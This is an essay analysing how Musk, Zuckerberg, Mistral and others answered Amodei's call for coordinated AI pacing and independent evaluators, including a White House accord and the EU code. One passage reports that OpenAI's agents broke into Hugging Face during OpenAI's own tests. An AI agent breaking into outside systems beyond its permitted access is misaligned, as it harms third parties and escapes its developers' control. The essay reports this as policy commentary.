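In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that laboratories in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments eventually reach some agreement that includes China, as Alberto explains in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Musk supported the proposal. In July he had suggested that rival laboratories, including Chinese ones, have a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he told The Economist, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. That same month, xAI launched Grok 4.5 without a safety report. xAI does not appear to have slowed down since September. That is consistent with Musk's position on pacing, because he endorsed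 a slowdown that companies would make together, and they never agreed on one. But he could have published xAI's test results on time without such an agreement.

Zuckerberg rejected coordination, writing that each company has "the responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that companies already face "significant liability" for harm and that customers won't want agents that disobey them. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same. He also urged companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build self-improving systems.

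The delay is a point in Meta's favour, but it differs from Amodei's proposal that companies slow the improvement of their models. Meta postponed the release of a product and could have kept training stronger models in the meantime.

Zuckerberg's argument about incentives is strongest when a faulty agent harms the person who bought it, and weaker for open weights. Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because it did not want developers to be liable for what others do with their models. A company can't cite liability as proof that it will be careful while opposing liability for one of the main dangers.

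Mensch replied to Amodei, "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. In a statement, Mistral accused some established companies of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors", as Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. France's finance minister also suspected that the leaders wanted to keep their lead by having everyone behind them slow down.

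This suspicion needs explaining, because a slowdown by the leaders alone would help Mistral catch up. But a slowdown would hurt Mistral if it covered everyone, or if it came with rules for any company approaching the frontier. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German developer, objected to such rules when he told Loeve and colleagues that "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open development near the frontier. Amodei could meet much of this objection by exempting companies until their models reached the capabilities that worried him. But Mensch expects Mistral's next model to close the gap with the American laboratories "very significantly", so the exemption might not cover Mistral for long.

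Mensch also accused some competitors of using the safety debate as "a cover for the negligence" of their own conduct, Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'*. He said that AI agents with many tools can do unexpected things, that companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral gives its customers ways to monitor theirs. This fits his view that the people who use a model should make it safe, but his accusation of negligence does not. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and no customer had built an application that could have stopped them. If OpenAI was negligent, then model developers have safety duties too.

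Other supporters of openness judged Amodei's proposals separately. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face wanted development to accelerate but endorsed independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Loeve and colleagues. Zuckerberg called using independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, Mathur (2026) wrote in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Evaluators don't prevent a company from publishing weights, and they needn't delay a release if they start early enough.

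Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, blamed Meta for ending hopes of a slowdown, since coordination fails if one party refuses. Meta did make agreement harder, especially once it had a model close to the best, but it was not the only obstacle. Trump also refused, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto noted.

### The White House accord

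On 29 September, Zuckerberg, Musk and executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
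- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord is voluntary. It doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Kristian Kersting, a German professor of AI, had objected that Amodei's plan would let large companies choose their own inspectors and decide what counted as dangerous, and the accord has the same weakness.

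The accord's wording is close to Zuckerberg's reply to Amodei two weeks earlier. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The accord's four layers don't mention pace. Zuckerberg welcomed it as "a significant positive step". He had already announced that Meta's independent directors would have authority over its safety criteria, so he had to change relatively little under the accord.

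Signing may have required more of Musk, who had said in February that safety was everyone's job. He accepted that some people at xAI must be specifically assigned to check its safeguards.

Mistral's absence tells us very little about its views. Every signatory was American, and there is no sign that the White House invited Mistral.

### Location, copyright and distance from the frontier

Meta and Mistral both publish open weights, but Mistral signed the EU code and Meta refused, so openness can't explain both decisions. Location may explain Mistral's, since refusing Europe's own code would be awkward for a French company that sells itself as Europe's alternative to American suppliers. Being American doesn't explain Meta's refusal, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed. The American government's criticism of the code, which Bertuzzi reported, may have made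 it easier for Meta to refuse, but the other American companies signed in spite of it.

Concerns about copyright explain xAI's answer well. The company signed the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on what goes into a model, and it has since gone to court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data in California. Meta may have had similar concerns, but it could also have signed only the safety chapter. Companies may sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026.

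Meta did sign another voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated images and text, so it doesn't refuse European codes on principle. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reported that Meta wanted the rules to remain practical and not add unnecessary complexity. Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024, so signing probably required little extra work.

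A company's distance from the frontier affects how much a safety measure burdens it. The Commission lets companies sign the safety chapter even if none of their models pose a systemic risk. If Mistral was such a company in 2025, signing would have placed little burden on it. A general slowdown could do Mistral a great deal of harm, because it loses business to cheaper Chinese models as well as to American ones. The German search engine Ecosia said it halved its costs by switching from Mistral to Chinese models, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*. If Chinese developers ignored a slowdown, Mistral would lose more business to them.

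Being behind also explains Meta's answer on pacing fairly well, because in September the company was still catching up and was about to launch the much stronger Muse Wonder. But xAI was behind too, and Musk endorsed the slowdown. His belief that AI could destroy humanity better explains his endorsement. That belief also fits his support for SB 1047 and the EU's safety chapter, neither of which would have done much to restrict the political answers he wants Grok to give.

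Meta's answers fit a preference for controlling its own safety decisions. It accepted the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, which let it set its own thresholds or choose its own auditor. It refused the EU code and a coordinated slowdown, which would have given outsiders more say. An openness advocate could have signed all four, since none would have banned open weights.
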